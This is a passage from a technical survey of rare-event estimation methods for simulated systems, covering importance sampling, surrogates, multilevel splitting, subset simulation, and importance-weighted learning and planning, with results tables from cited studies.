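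The gradient in the policy-gradient method is a weighted average, so a few runs with large weights can dominate it. Delecki and colleagues avoid this by keeping a fixed population of N trajectories that gradually comes to resemble the true failures. They first replace the yes-or-no failure condition with a smooth one. If f(τ) is the score and γ the threshold, a trajectory's relaxed weight is

w̃(τ) = w(τ) / (1 + exp(−(f(τ) − γ)/β)).

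With β = 0.01, a safe trajectory well below the threshold gains a factor of e in relaxed weight for every 0.01 by which its score rises. The method can therefore improve before any run has failed, provided the score rises steadily on the way to failure. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Simulate N new trajectories from the current proposal.
2. Pair each new trajectory with one in the population and replace the old one with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old).
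3. Adjust the neural network so that the disturbances in the population become more probable under the proposal.

In step 3 all N trajectories count equally, so a single huge weight can't dominate the fit. A very large weight can still slow the method down, because its trajectory may stay in the population for many iterations. The probability estimate still uses ordinary importance weights and the original failure condition.

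Delecki and colleagues test four systems. In the crosswalk test, a pedestrian's movements and the car's perception of them are random. In the collision-avoidance test, an intruding aircraft varies its vertical speed. The last test adds sensor errors to an automatic system that prevents an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. Each trial again has 50,000 runs, and the reported errors are averages over ten trials.

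| System | Failure rate | Steps | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The policy-gradient method underestimated both aircraft risks by 91% on average. The cross-entropy baseline, which applies the same disturbance distribution at every step, pushed the pendulum only one way and mostly sent the intruding aircraft in from below. The new method used a single state-dependent Gaussian proposal and covered falls to both sides and intruders from above and below. This suggests that Corso and colleagues' single proposal missed a side because of how they trained it, rather than because a Gaussian proposal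 can't cover both.

The learned proposals also show how the systems fail. In the crosswalk test, the pedestrian steps into the road and then slows down, which keeps them in front of the car for longer. For the F-16, the proposal increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller should start to pull up, and the controller then pulls up too late.

The reference values limit how precisely these results can be judged. Delecki and colleagues estimated each true failure rate from 10⁷ crude runs, which produce about 200 failures for the pendulum and 660 for the F-16. The estimates therefore have relative errors of 4% to 7%, about as large as the biases reported for the new method. The tests show that the method is far better than the baselines at failure rates of a few in 100,000, where checking against crude simulation is still practical. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ that check would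 be impractical, and training would have to start much further from failure.

### Surrogates for slow simulators

Doing 50,000 runs is impractical if each one takes an hour. The analyst can instead fit a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of the score, to a small number of full simulations. The surrogate can evaluate thousands of candidate inputs with very little computation, so the analyst can run the full simulator only on the most informative ones.

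Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, combine a neural-network surrogate with a form of the cross-entropy method. In most of their tests, they fit the first surrogate to 512 simulations under the true distribution. In each round, they draw 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and select 70 for full simulation. They choose candidates that the surrogate places near the failure boundary, but spread them across different regions. They then refit the surrogate and use it to update the proposal.

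At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the first 512 simulations will usually contain no failures, so the surrogate has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates in the wrong direction, later simulations may correct it, but only in regions where the proposal generates candidates.

Gao and Karniadakis compare this method with the same cross-entropy method using the full simulator throughout, and with a version that picks simulations at random from the candidates. The errors in the table are for the average estimate over 50 repetitions.

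| Problem | Failure probability | Runs with full simulator only | Runs for one surrogate study | Error, selected runs | Error, random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure modes, 2 inputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 11,000 | about 220 | 2.4% | 39% |
| Diffusion, 100 inputs | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,100 | about 720 | 2.9% | 22% |
| Nonlinear heating, 100 inputs | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,200 | about 720 | 1.2% | 63% |
| Heat conduction, 100 inputs | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,200 | about 720 | 0.8% | 42% |

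All four random-selection estimates were too low. In the diffusion problem, an older method based on a Gaussian process stopped after 220 simulations and returned zero. Its stopping rule was satisfied even though the surrogate hadn't classified any samples as failures.

Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 simulations for the three problems with 100 inputs, but this counts only a fiftieth of the first 512, which they reuse in all 50 repetitions. An analyst doing one study has to run all 512, so the method reduces the number of simulations by a factor of about 6 rather than about 19. Because every repetition starts from the same surrogate, the spread between repetitions also omits the variation due to the first sample. Their count includes no full simulations for the final estimate, so the estimate depends on the surrogate classifying failures correctly.

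The method also requires the number of modes in advance. Gao and Karniadakis set the number of mixture components to the number of dominant failure modes in each problem. In the four-mode problem, they also fitted the mixture from ten starting points in each round to avoid losing a mode. That problem is a benchmark with known modes, so the right number of components was clear from the start.

Renganathan and Booth try to find failure regions without knowing how many there are. Their Gaussian process surrogate gives a probability π(u) that input u fails, given the simulations so far. They draw most new inputs from a distribution proportional to the true density times π(u)^0.97, and the rest from the true distribution. The share from the true distribution falls towards zero, but slowly enough that, with unlimited simulations, sampling would eventually reach every region.

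In a test with two inputs and four failure regions, the five starting simulations missed three regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th. For a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, the estimate settled after about 200 simulations.

The guarantee of finding every region applies only in the limit. In the test, at most 150 of the 500 later simulations (30%) are drawn from the true distribution, and the chance that any of them lands in a region with probability 10⁻⁵ is at most 0.15%. The missing regions must therefore have been found mainly because the surrogate's predictions there were uncertain, which made π(u) noticeable. This is plausible with two inputs, where a few dozen points cover the space reasonably well, but it would be much harder to achieve with hundreds of inputs.

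To correct errors in the surrogate, Renganathan and Booth add two averages:

estimate = (average of w × surrogate's failure indicator over many cheap samples) + (average of w × (true indicator − surrogate's indicator) over the full simulations).

To remove the surrogate's bias reliably, the second average needs full simulations that weren't used to fit the surrogate, which adds computation. The Gaussian process surrogate passes exactly through every simulation used to fit it, so it classifies those simulations perfectly. If the second average reuses them, the correction is zero and the estimate depends on the surrogate alone.

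In both papers, the inputs are a fixed list of numbers drawn before the simulation starts. Listing all the disturbances in a run puts a sequential system in this form, but the list quickly becomes long. The crosswalk has 5 disturbances at each of 100 steps, or 500 inputs, and the F-16 has 1,200. Gao and Karniadakis's tests used at most 100.

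## Splitting and trajectory sampling when no good tilt can be found

An analyst who can't find a good tilt can leave the simulator's probabilities alone and select trajectories instead. *Splitting* copies trajectories that come closer to the catastrophe and drops others, which divides one very rare event into several fairly common ones. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 as a way to calculate how particles pass through matter.

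### How splitting works

The analyst first chooses a *score function*, which assigns each state a number for how close it is to the catastrophe, and then a series of rising thresholds that ends with failure itself. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, analyse the basic version:

1. Simulate N trajectories with the true probabilities until each one reaches the first threshold or ends safely.
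2. Save the state of every trajectory that reaches the threshold, and make several copies of it.
3. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next threshold or ends safely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last threshold.

The estimate of p is the number of copies that fail, divided by N and by the number of copies per trajectory at each threshold. This amounts to multiplying the fractions of runs that succeed at each stage:

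p = P(reach threshold 1) × P(reach threshold 2, given threshold 1) × …

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and six stages each have a success probability of 0.1. Suppose also, as in the ideal case, that every state at a threshold has the same chance of going on to fail. If N runs start at each stage, each estimated fraction has relative variance 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. The six variances add up to about 54/N, so a relative error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 partial runs in total. Crude Monte Carlo needs 10⁸ complete runs for the same error.

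The exact spacing of the thresholds matters little. Bisewski, Crommelin and Mandjes (2019), in *Rare event simulation for steady-state probabilities via recurrency cycles*, calculate that the best success probability per stage is about 0.2. For p = 10⁻⁶ this means nine stages and about 29,500 partial runs, a saving of less than 10%.

The number of copies matters more. Ten copies per trajectory keep the population steady when one run in ten succeeds. With five copies, the population halves at every threshold, falling from 5,400 runs to about 170 by the sixth stage. With 20 copies, it doubles each time and reaches about 173,000.

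### Letting the runs set the thresholds

Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids both choices by keeping the population fixed and taking the thresholds from the simulated scores. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, give this version:

1. Simulate n complete trajectories, and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Discard the trajectory with the lowest of these maximum scores.
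3. Pick one of the others at random, copy it up to the moment it first exceeds the discarded trajectory's score, and simulate the rest with fresh random numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every trajectory has reached the final threshold.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n. With n = 1,000 trajectories, the factor is 0.999, and about 13,800 rounds bring the product down to 10⁻⁶. If the final threshold doesn't coincide with failure, the analyst also multiplies by the fraction of the final trajectories that fail. If several trajectories tie for the lowest score, the algorithm replaces all of them and adjusts the factor.

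In the ideal case, the relative variance is about −log(p)/n. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, notes that this equals the limit for fixed thresholds with the best spacing. For p = 10⁻⁶, about 1,400 trajectories and 19,000 partial replacements give a relative error of about 10%.

The estimator is unbiased for any score, under the mild condition that every failure reaches the final threshold. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, warns that using a fixed rule to choose which trajectories to drop or copy introduces bias, so the choice must be random. Gozzo uses the method to price options that pay out only after an unlikely price movement, and reports a gain of up to 200-fold over crude Monte Carlo.

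### What the simulator must allow

Splitting treats the simulator as a black box. The analyst doesn't need to know the density of any disturbance, and the estimate contains no per-step weights that could grow over a long run.

Splitting requires the analyst to save a state and restart from it. That state must include everything that affects the future, such as a controller's memory. The simulator must also keep drawing random numbers after the copying point, or all copies will follow the same path. Splitting partway through a run therefore achieves nothing if only the starting state is random. Likewise, copies of a language model's partly written answer diverge only if the model samples its words at random.

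When a good tilt is available, it usually takes far fewer runs than splitting. In the gambler's ruin example, a counter must reach 20 before 0. Siegmund's tilt needs 75 complete runs, while splitting at every whole number needs about 2,700 partial runs at each of 19 stages, or about 51,000 in total.

### The score has to rank the states correctly

Bisewski and colleagues point out that the hitting probability h(x), or any increasing function of it, is an ideal score. All states at a given threshold then have about the same chance of failure, so it doesn't matter which of them the simulation copies.

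Splitting requires less than tilting because it only needs the states in the right order, while the ideal tilt depends on the slope of log h. In gambler's ruin, the counter is an ideal score even if the analyst doesn't know the probabilities of moving up or down.

How to rank the states isn't always so obvious. In the 16-step reservoir, a level of 8 after step 8 has a 0.2% chance of leading to a flood. The same level after step 15 has a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, because a single shock would have to supply the remaining 8 units. A score based on the level alone treats these states as equal and fills the population with trajectories that rose too late. For events defined at a fixed time, Bréhier and Lelièvre therefore construct scores that depend on both time and state.

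A poor score leaves the estimator unbiased but can remove all of its advantage. For the version that drops one trajectory per round, Gozzo cites bounds that place n times the variance between −p² log p and 2p(1 − p) for large n, where n is the number of trajectories. At p = 10⁻⁶, the relative variance therefore lies between 13.8/n and 2,000,000/n. The upper bound is twice the variance of crude Monte Carlo with n trajectories, and splitting also requires extra simulation.

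### When the thresholds follow the wrong route

The most likely way to reach an intermediate threshold may not be the way that leads to failure. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches a threshold. Of the runs that reach it, 999 in 1,000 arrive in state A, where the chance of failure is 10⁻⁶, and the rest arrive in state B, where it is 0.1. State B then accounts for 99% of all failures, and the overall failure probability p is about 10⁻⁷.

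A study with 100,000 initial runs gets about 100 arrivals at the threshold, and there is a 90% chance that all of them are in state A. In that case, even if the analyst copies each arrival a million times, the estimate will settle near 10⁻⁹, a hundred times too low, because the extra copies make the estimate for state A more precise but don't produce state B.

Glasserman and colleagues call this *apparent bias* because the estimator is unbiased, but almost every study gives a value that is too low. They show that splitting loses efficiency if an intermediate state is rare among the trajectories that reach its threshold but common among those that go on to fail. The most likely route to each threshold therefore has to agree with the most likely route to failure, and choosing thresholds that meet this condition requires largely the same knowledge as choosing a tilt.

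They tested the effect on two queues in series, where the rare event was a large backlog at both stations together. The intermediate thresholds were smaller backlogs of the same kind. Each test ran for 16 hours and simulated about 12 billion transitions, and exact numerical values were available for comparison.

In one setting, the first queue typically grows beyond its target and then drains into the second. Trajectories that reach a large backlog therefore pass the lower thresholds with a much longer first queue than most others that get that far. The estimates for the rarest events were too low by orders of magnitude, in one case by a factor of about 100,000.

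In another setting, the two queues grow together, so the thresholds match the route to failure. The estimates were much better, but their relative error still grew as the event became rarer, and at the rarest level the 99% confidence interval was far from the true value. Some trajectories reach an intermediate threshold by an unlikely route and are then unusually likely to fail, which prevents asymptotic efficiency.

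In earlier work by the same researchers, where the event became rare along essentially one dimension, splitting achieved relative errors below 20% in under ten minutes on the same computer.

### A climate-like model and a rotating process

Bisewski and colleagues apply splitting to the fraction of time that a system spends in a rare condition over the long run. Their method, recurrent multilevel splitting, divides the simulation into cycles, each of which starts when the system enters a chosen set of ordinary states. The wanted fraction is

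(cycles per time step) × (average number of steps per cycle spent in the rare condition).

A long crude simulation gives the number of cycles per step and a set of starting states. Splitting then estimates the average time a cycle spends in the rare condition, although nearly every cycle spends no time there.

Their main nonlinear test is a climate-like model with two slow variables, two fast ones and random forcing. The system switches irregularly between two regimes. The rare condition is a high value of one slow variable, and the score is the value of that variable. The gain in the table is the amount of computation crude Monte Carlo needs divided by the amount splitting needs for the same accuracy.

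| Threshold | Estimated probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
| 17.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 270 |
| 18.5 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,522 |

At the highest threshold, crude Monte Carlo gave 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 8.5%, so the two estimates are consistent. The simple score works because the variable rises gradually to the extreme.

A second test removes that advantage. The state is a point in the plane that random noise moves while the dynamics pull it towards the origin and rotate it. The rare condition is a large first coordinate, with probability 10⁻⁶, and the score is again that coordinate. As the rotation speed increases from 0.5 to 3, the gain falls from 31.9 to 1.0. With fast rotation, the point usually reaches the rare region by moving far out in another direction and then swinging round, and the score doesn't count the outward movement as progress.

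At the highest speed, the estimate was still only 4% too low, in line with its relative error. The poor score made splitting no better than crude simulation, but it didn't make the estimate misleading. Bisewski and colleagues had chosen the number of runs to give a relative error of 0.5% with a good score, but the actual error was eight times larger. Such a discrepancy suggests that the score is poor, but it can't reveal a route that the simulation never takes.

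### Failures that come without warning

Splitting needs intermediate stages. In the heavy-tailed reservoir from earlier, nearly every failure is caused by a single shock above 100, which has probability 10⁻⁶ per step. Suppose the tail falls as the inverse square of shock size. A trajectory that has reached 20 still needs a shock above 80, which is only about 1.6 times as likely as one above 100. Most of the rarity therefore remains in the last stage, however many thresholds the analyst places below it.

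*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, can avoid this problem. It makes small changes to the whole list of disturbances in a run, instead of restarting a trajectory partway through, and applies its thresholds to the outcome of the complete run. With the inverse-square tail, about a tenth of the trajectories that end above 32 also end above 100, so the method can raise the outcome in stages by enlarging the one big shock.

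The changes use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which produces a sequence of samples by repeatedly altering the current one. For independent standard normal disturbances u, one possible step is:

1. Propose u′ = 0.9u + 0.436z, where z is a list of fresh standard normal numbers.
2. Simulate the complete run with u′.
3. Accept u′ if its score is still above the current threshold. Otherwise keep u and count it again.

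The proposal leaves the true distribution unchanged, because 0.9² + 0.436² ≈ 1. After enough steps, the samples therefore follow the true distribution conditioned on exceeding the threshold.

For the reservoir that can fail in flood or drought, the score is the final |S|. Thresholds at 6.6, 10.3, 13.2 and 15.6 each keep a tenth of the trajectories, and 63% of those above 15.6 also reach 16. Multiplying the fractions gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, the correct probability. Unlike the cross-entropy method, subset simulation has no shift to fit, so it can keep trajectories from both sides, although a small population may lose one side by chance.

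Consecutive samples resemble each other, so the method needs more runs than the formula for independent samples gives. Bréhier adds that the exact results for adaptive splitting in his ideal setting assume exact draws from the conditional distribution, and Markov chain steps only approximate such draws.

### Sampling complete failure trajectories

If the analyst has a failed trajectory, they can start the same steps from it and accept only trajectories that also fail. The chain's long-run distribution is then the zero-variance distribution, so its samples show how failures typically happen. Transition path sampling, a related method from chemical physics, keeps part of a trajectory that reached the rare event and simulates the rest again.

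In the reservoir example, about a third of the proposals made from a trajectory that ends at 17 are acceptable. A single proposal would have to land 18 standard deviations below its mean to jump from there to a drought. In practice, a chain that starts with a flood will produce only floods, so the analyst needs either a starting example of each failure mode or a special move between them. Reversing the sign of every shock would work as that move here.

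An analyst can't estimate p from a collection of failures alone, because multiplying the probability of every failure by ten would leave their relative frequencies, and therefore the chain's output, unchanged. Estimating p requires the series of thresholds in subset simulation or a second stage of importance sampling.

### The affine-invariant Langevin method

Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling*, use this two-stage approach. Their method starts with a function G(u) that is zero or negative when the inputs u cause the rare event. It then samples from

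true density of u × exp(−max(0, G(u))²/(2R)).

Inputs that cause the event keep their true relative probabilities, while other inputs become less likely the further they are from causing it. As R goes to zero, this distribution approaches the zero-variance distribution.

A group of simulated particles explores the distribution, with each particle moving towards the event with some random noise added. The group's current spread sets the size and direction of the steps, so the group can adapt to a long, narrow failure region. One version needs the gradient of G, while another estimates the direction from correlations between the particles' inputs and their values of G. The analyst then fits a mixture of normal distributions to the particles and uses the mixture as a proposal.

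The first test has two inputs and a failure probability of 0.42%. In the second, the rare event is that a system stays close to an unstable rest point, which has a probability of about 0.06%. All the randomness is in the starting position, so splitting would be useless. The third follows three vortices, a simplified model of a blocked weather pattern, and the rare event is that they stay close to forming an equilateral triangle. In all three, the estimation error fell at the usual Monte Carlo rate as Chakraborty and colleagues drew more samples from the fitted proposal.

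These results don't show a saving in simulator runs. In the first test, moving a group of 1,000 particles through 10,000 steps takes ten million evaluations of G, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need about 24,000 runs for 10% accuracy. The vortex test takes about five million simulations before the importance sampling begins.

The method compares better with crude simulation on a rarer version of the first test. Chakraborty and colleagues report stable estimates but give no reference value. A one-dimensional numerical integral gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Crude simulation would therefore need about 1.4 × 10¹¹ runs, compared with 40 million evaluations for 1,000 particles.

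Their algorithm also divides by the sum of the importance weights instead of the number of samples. That sum is reliable only if the proposal covers ordinary outcomes as well as failures. In the flood-only reservoir with a shift of 1, dividing by it would typically make a 450-run estimate several times too high. When both densities are known, as they are here, dividing by the number of samples avoids this problem.

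### Fixing both ends of the trajectory

A *stochastic bridge* fixes where the trajectory starts and ends, then fills in the steps between. The analyst draws the end state from a distribution that covers the failure region, then simulates a path conditioned on ending at that state. *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* shows that this is another form of importance sampling. If the bridge follows the true conditional distribution, the weight is the true probability of the end state divided by its probability under the analyst's distribution.

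In the flood-only reservoir, the analyst could draw the final level as 16 plus an exponential variable with mean 1. To fill in the path, the simulator draws 16 ordinary shocks and adds the same amount to each so that they sum to that level. Every run ends in a flood, and the weights are so nearly equal that a single run has a relative error of about 10%. The standard tilt needs 450 runs for the same accuracy.

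The method is this efficient because the distribution of the final level is known exactly. For a nonlinear simulator, the analyst would need the probability of reaching the chosen end from each intermediate state, which is usually as hard to find as h. Where these calculations are feasible, according to the paper, bridges work better than exponential tilting for rare jumps between long-lived states, such as the two wells of a double-well system.

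### Searches that return examples of failure

*Adversarial search* looks for disturbances that make a system fail. It may maximise a score, the severity of the failure or the likelihood of the failing run, and it needs no randomness in the simulator. It returns one or more examples of failures.

Such an example gives a lower bound on p if the run's probability is positive and the analyst can calculate it. In the insurance fund, finding the sequence of six large claims shows that p is at least 10⁻⁶. With continuous disturbances, any single run has probability zero, so one example gives no bound.

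Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, offer a newer kind of search. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model to generate a test scenario together with the system's behaviour in it. They then multiply the model's density by exp(βS), where S is a score learned from runs of the real simulator.

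Generating the scenario and the system's behaviour together helps when failure requires both a rare scenario and rare behaviour. If one scenario in 1,000 is dangerous and the system fails in one in 1,000 of those, drawing a scenario and then a behaviour finds a failure about once in a million attempts. Sampling only dangerous scenarios still leaves a failure rate of one in 1,000. Tilting the joint distribution makes both the dangerous scenarios and the behaviour that causes failure more common.

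The tilt works only if the score ranks failures above safe runs. Suppose one run in a million is a failure with a score of 1, and all other runs have a score of 0. With β = 13.8, half of the generated runs are failures. If one safe run in 1,000 also has a score of 1, failures never exceed about 0.1% of the generated runs, however large β becomes.

Khandait and colleagues present the method as exact importance sampling, but with respect to the learned model. They don't require that model to match the real system, so reweighting its samples recovers the failure probability under the model, which may be very different from p. This is acceptable for finding failures, because the real simulator can confirm each candidate.

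Examples from a search can still improve a probability estimate. The analyst can use them as centres for a mixture proposal, starting points for Markov chains, or a test of whether a score ranks known routes to failure correctly. The final estimate must come from new runs with known weights or from a splitting method.

### Matching the method to the problem

The table lists what each method needs to work well.

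| Method | Knowledge needed | Simulator access | Randomness needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | None | Complete runs | Any | Probability |
| Constant tilt or mixture | Direction of each important failure mode | Control of disturbances | Known distribution | Probability |
| State-dependent tilt | Approximate slope of log h | Control of disturbances and a view of the state | Known distribution at each step | Probability |
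| Learned proposal | A score that rises before failure, or a starting proposal that produces failures | Control of disturbances, and of the state if the tilt uses it | Known distribution | Probability |
| Splitting | A score that ranks states roughly as h does | Saving, copying and restarting states | Fresh randomness after each copy | Probability |
| Subset simulation | A score for complete runs | Control of all disturbances | Known distribution, at the start or throughout | Probability |
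| Markov chain over failures | An example of each failure mode | Control of all disturbances | Known distribution | Typical failures |
| Langevin sampling with a fitted proposal | A continuous measure of distance from failure | Control of all inputs | Continuous inputs with known density | Probability |
| Bridge | Important end states and the probabilities of reaching them | Transition probabilities inside the model | Random steps | Probability |
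| DiffTilt | Training data and a score that ranks failures first | Complete runs of chosen scenarios | Varied scenarios | Examples |
| Adversarial search | An objective to maximise | Control of inputs | None | Examples |

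## Training and choosing policies with oversampled catastrophes

To improve a policy, an analyst has to estimate quantities other than its failure probability p, such as the policy's *value* (its expected total reward, including rare losses) and the gradient of that value, which shows how to adjust the policy's parameters. Both are averages over trajectories, so importance sampling applies to them as it does to p. But the weights now affect which policy the analyst ends up with, and a tilt that suits one policy may be useless for the next.

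### Leaving out the weights

The insurance fund from the first section collapses if a large claim arrives in each of six months, an event with probability 10⁻⁶. Suppose a collapse would cost $1 million and the manager can buy full cover against it for $50. The expected loss is only $1, so a manager who cares about the average should not buy the cover.

With the monthly claim probability raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the fund collapses in 53% of runs. A learning algorithm that averages these losses without weights gets an expected loss of about $531,000, so it learns to buy cover at any price below that. This would be the best policy if large claims arrived in nine months out of ten. With the weights, each simulated collapse counts as $1.88 instead of $1 million, and the average returns to $1.

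The frequencies matter here because the manager has to decide before seeing the claims. A robot that can see a steep slope ahead, by contrast, can respond to slopes differently from other terrain, so meeting them more often in training does not change the best response.

### When the policy moves away from the tilt

Suppose the reservoir can fail by flood (a final level of at least 16) or drought (at most −16), and the analyst shifts every shock up by 1. The operator considers starting 8 units lower. Under the original, unshifted distribution, the shocks must then sum to at least 24 to cause a flood, which has probability 10⁻⁹, but a sum of −8 or less causes a drought, which has probability 2.3%.

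In the tilted simulation, a sum of −8 is six standard deviations below the mean, so 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no droughts. They will contain about 230 floods and give a failure probability near 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of about 8%. The lower start appears to be about 32,000 times safer than the old one, but it is about 360 times more dangerous. Optimisation makes such errors more likely because it selects policies with low estimated risk, and an estimate can be low because the proposal hardly ever produces that policy's failures.

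The tilt therefore has to change with the policy, but the analyst doesn't know the best policy in advance. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, call this a "curse of circularity" because finding a good decision requires a good tilt, which in turn depends on the decision. Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling*, update the decision and the tilt together in small steps. For convex problems with linear constraints, they prove that the random error in the decision eventually becomes as small as if the analyst had always known the best proposal in the chosen family.

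That guarantee doesn't limit how long the process takes. Lam and Meesena show that it can take far too long, even with an excellent tilt at every step. In their example, stochastic gradient descent looks for an extreme quantile of a standard normal variable by repeatedly adjusting a decision using a noisy estimate of the slope. It starts at 0, where the slope is enormous. With a step size of 10⁻⁴, the first step overshoots the answer and lands at about 5.4. Beyond the answer the slope is less than 1, so each later step moves back by less than 10⁻⁴ on average. Smaller step sizes make the approach very slow, and larger ones overshoot even further.

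If the search starts on the cautious side of the answer, it converges reliably with a well-chosen step size. Lam and Meesena therefore recommend a *safe start*, a first decision whose catastrophe risk is already low. The tilt is still necessary with a safe start, because starting at 10, ordinary sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be as stable as tilted sampling.

### Rare events that the analyst can list

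Frank and colleagues treat a case in which the direction is known and the weights are simple. In state s, a rare event happens with small probability ε(s) and sends the system to a state drawn from a distribution g. Otherwise the next state comes from a second distribution, f, which also depends on the agent's action. The true probability of each next state is therefore

(1 − ε) × its probability under f + ε × its probability under g.

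The analyst must supply the set of rare-event states and the true ε. The analyst does not need to know the distributions f and g, because the simulator changes only how often the rare event happens, from ε to some ε̂. A step into a rare-event state has weight w = ε/ε̂, and any other step has weight w = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Frank and colleagues also assume that the agent's actions can neither cause nor prevent a rare event. This assumption fits a gust of wind or a broken cable, but not a crash that the policy causes.

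Ordinary temporal-difference learning estimates the value V(s) of each state under a fixed policy. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target, the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state. Frank and colleagues multiply this target by the weight of the step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)],

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. Accelerated Policy Evaluation, which Xu and colleagues test at the road intersection, has the same form of update without the discounting. The full algorithm also passes part of each correction back to states visited earlier.

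The algorithm keeps running averages of how much rare and ordinary transitions contribute to a state's value, and sets ε̂ to the rare transitions' share. In one of the paper's tests, a transition with probability 0.001 has an average reward of 10,000, while ordinary transitions have an average reward of about 1. With a discount factor of 0.7, the rare share is roughly 27%, so the simulator produces the event at about 270 times its true rate and gives it a weight of about 0.004.

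Frank and colleagues prove that, when a table stores a separate estimate for each state, the estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions. The proof requires lower and upper bounds on ε̂, so that both kinds of transition keep occurring. If a linear function of features replaces the table, the algorithm converges to the same answer as ordinary temporal-difference learning, including any error due to the features.

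In the test with the 10,000 reward, the algorithm performed almost as well as an earlier one that has access to and control over every transition probability. Ordinary temporal-difference learning did worse, even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps as the others.

The larger experiment evaluates a policy for building a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. The policy connects the cities with nine links and no spare routes, then adds capacity when a link reaches 90% of its limit. Each link fails about once every four years, and any failure leaves some traffic undelivered, which incurs a heavy penalty. The algorithm raises the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the network to 0.155, so that each link fails about once every 54 days. Frank and colleagues give the true daily probability as 0.00896, although nine independent links failing at the stated rate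 would give about 0.0062.

The value estimate converged quickly, while estimates from ordinary learning varied widely and reached the same value only in longer runs. Each run simulates ten years of daily traffic routing, so faster convergence matters. However, the algorithm only estimates the value of a fragile network accurately and doesn't search for a sturdier one.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to finding the best policy. An operator decides where to run a mobile user's computing service and whether to pay for a backup on another server. The paper combines the weights with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and proves that the method converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. Server failures are again independent of the operator's actions, so the list of rare states stays valid as the policy changes.

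### Planning one action at a time

A robot that plans online simulates possible futures before each action, acts, observes the result and plans again. DESPOT, a planner of this kind for agents that can't observe their state directly, searches for a good plan over a few hundred sampled scenarios. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, sample the scenarios from a proposal and reweight them. For a given policy, they show that the best proposal for the starting state s is

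q(s) ∝ b(s) √(E(v|s)² + Var(v|s)),

where b(s) is the current probability of state s and v is the total reward from there. The variance enters because the planner has to estimate the reward from each state by simulation too.

In the smallest test, a tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door gives −100 on the left and −10,000 on the right. The agent can listen first, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. When the tiger is on the right, the average total reward is −66 and the variance is about 567,000, so the formula puts the tiger behind the right door in 60% of scenarios. Without the variance term, it would do so in only 13%.

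Reweighting helps because the planner must still account for the tiger being on the right as that becomes less likely. After the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the probability that it is on the right falls to 0.18%, but opening the right door still has an expected reward of about −8. If 500 scenarios are drawn by ordinary sampling, there is a 41% chance that none has the tiger on the right, which would make that door look safe. With the proposal distribution, 32 scenarios were enough for nearly optimal results, which ordinary sampling did not reach with 500.

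The table gives average total rewards with 95% margins. The normalised version divides by the sum of the weights.

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Weighted | Weighted, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −2.20 ± 1.78 | 3.70 ± 0.49 | 3.75 ± 0.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −1.05 ± 0.27 | −0.87 ± 0.19 | −0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Mine clearing | −11.09 ± 2.45 | −3.45 ± 1.76 | −3.69 ± 1.80 |
| Rock sampling | 18.37 ± 0.28 | 18.30 ± 0.32 | 18.68 ± 0.28 |
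| Pac-Man variant | 317.90 ± 4.17 | 315.13 ± 4.92 | 326.92 ± 3.89 |

The gains are small or absent on the last two tasks, which are standard benchmarks that Luo and colleagues chose for reasons other than rare disasters.

The direction of the tilt comes partly from data and partly from people. For each task, Luo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations with the ordinary planner and grouped the states by a few hand-picked features, such as distance to the nearest mine. A disaster that happens once in a million runs would appear in only about 5% of such data sets, so this procedure suits moderately rare events.

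The planner also has to use a single proposal for every policy it compares. Luo and colleagues prove that this does little harm if the policies have similar means and variances of reward in every state. The reservoir's two starting levels are an example of policies that differ too much.

### Hard conditions and bad outcomes

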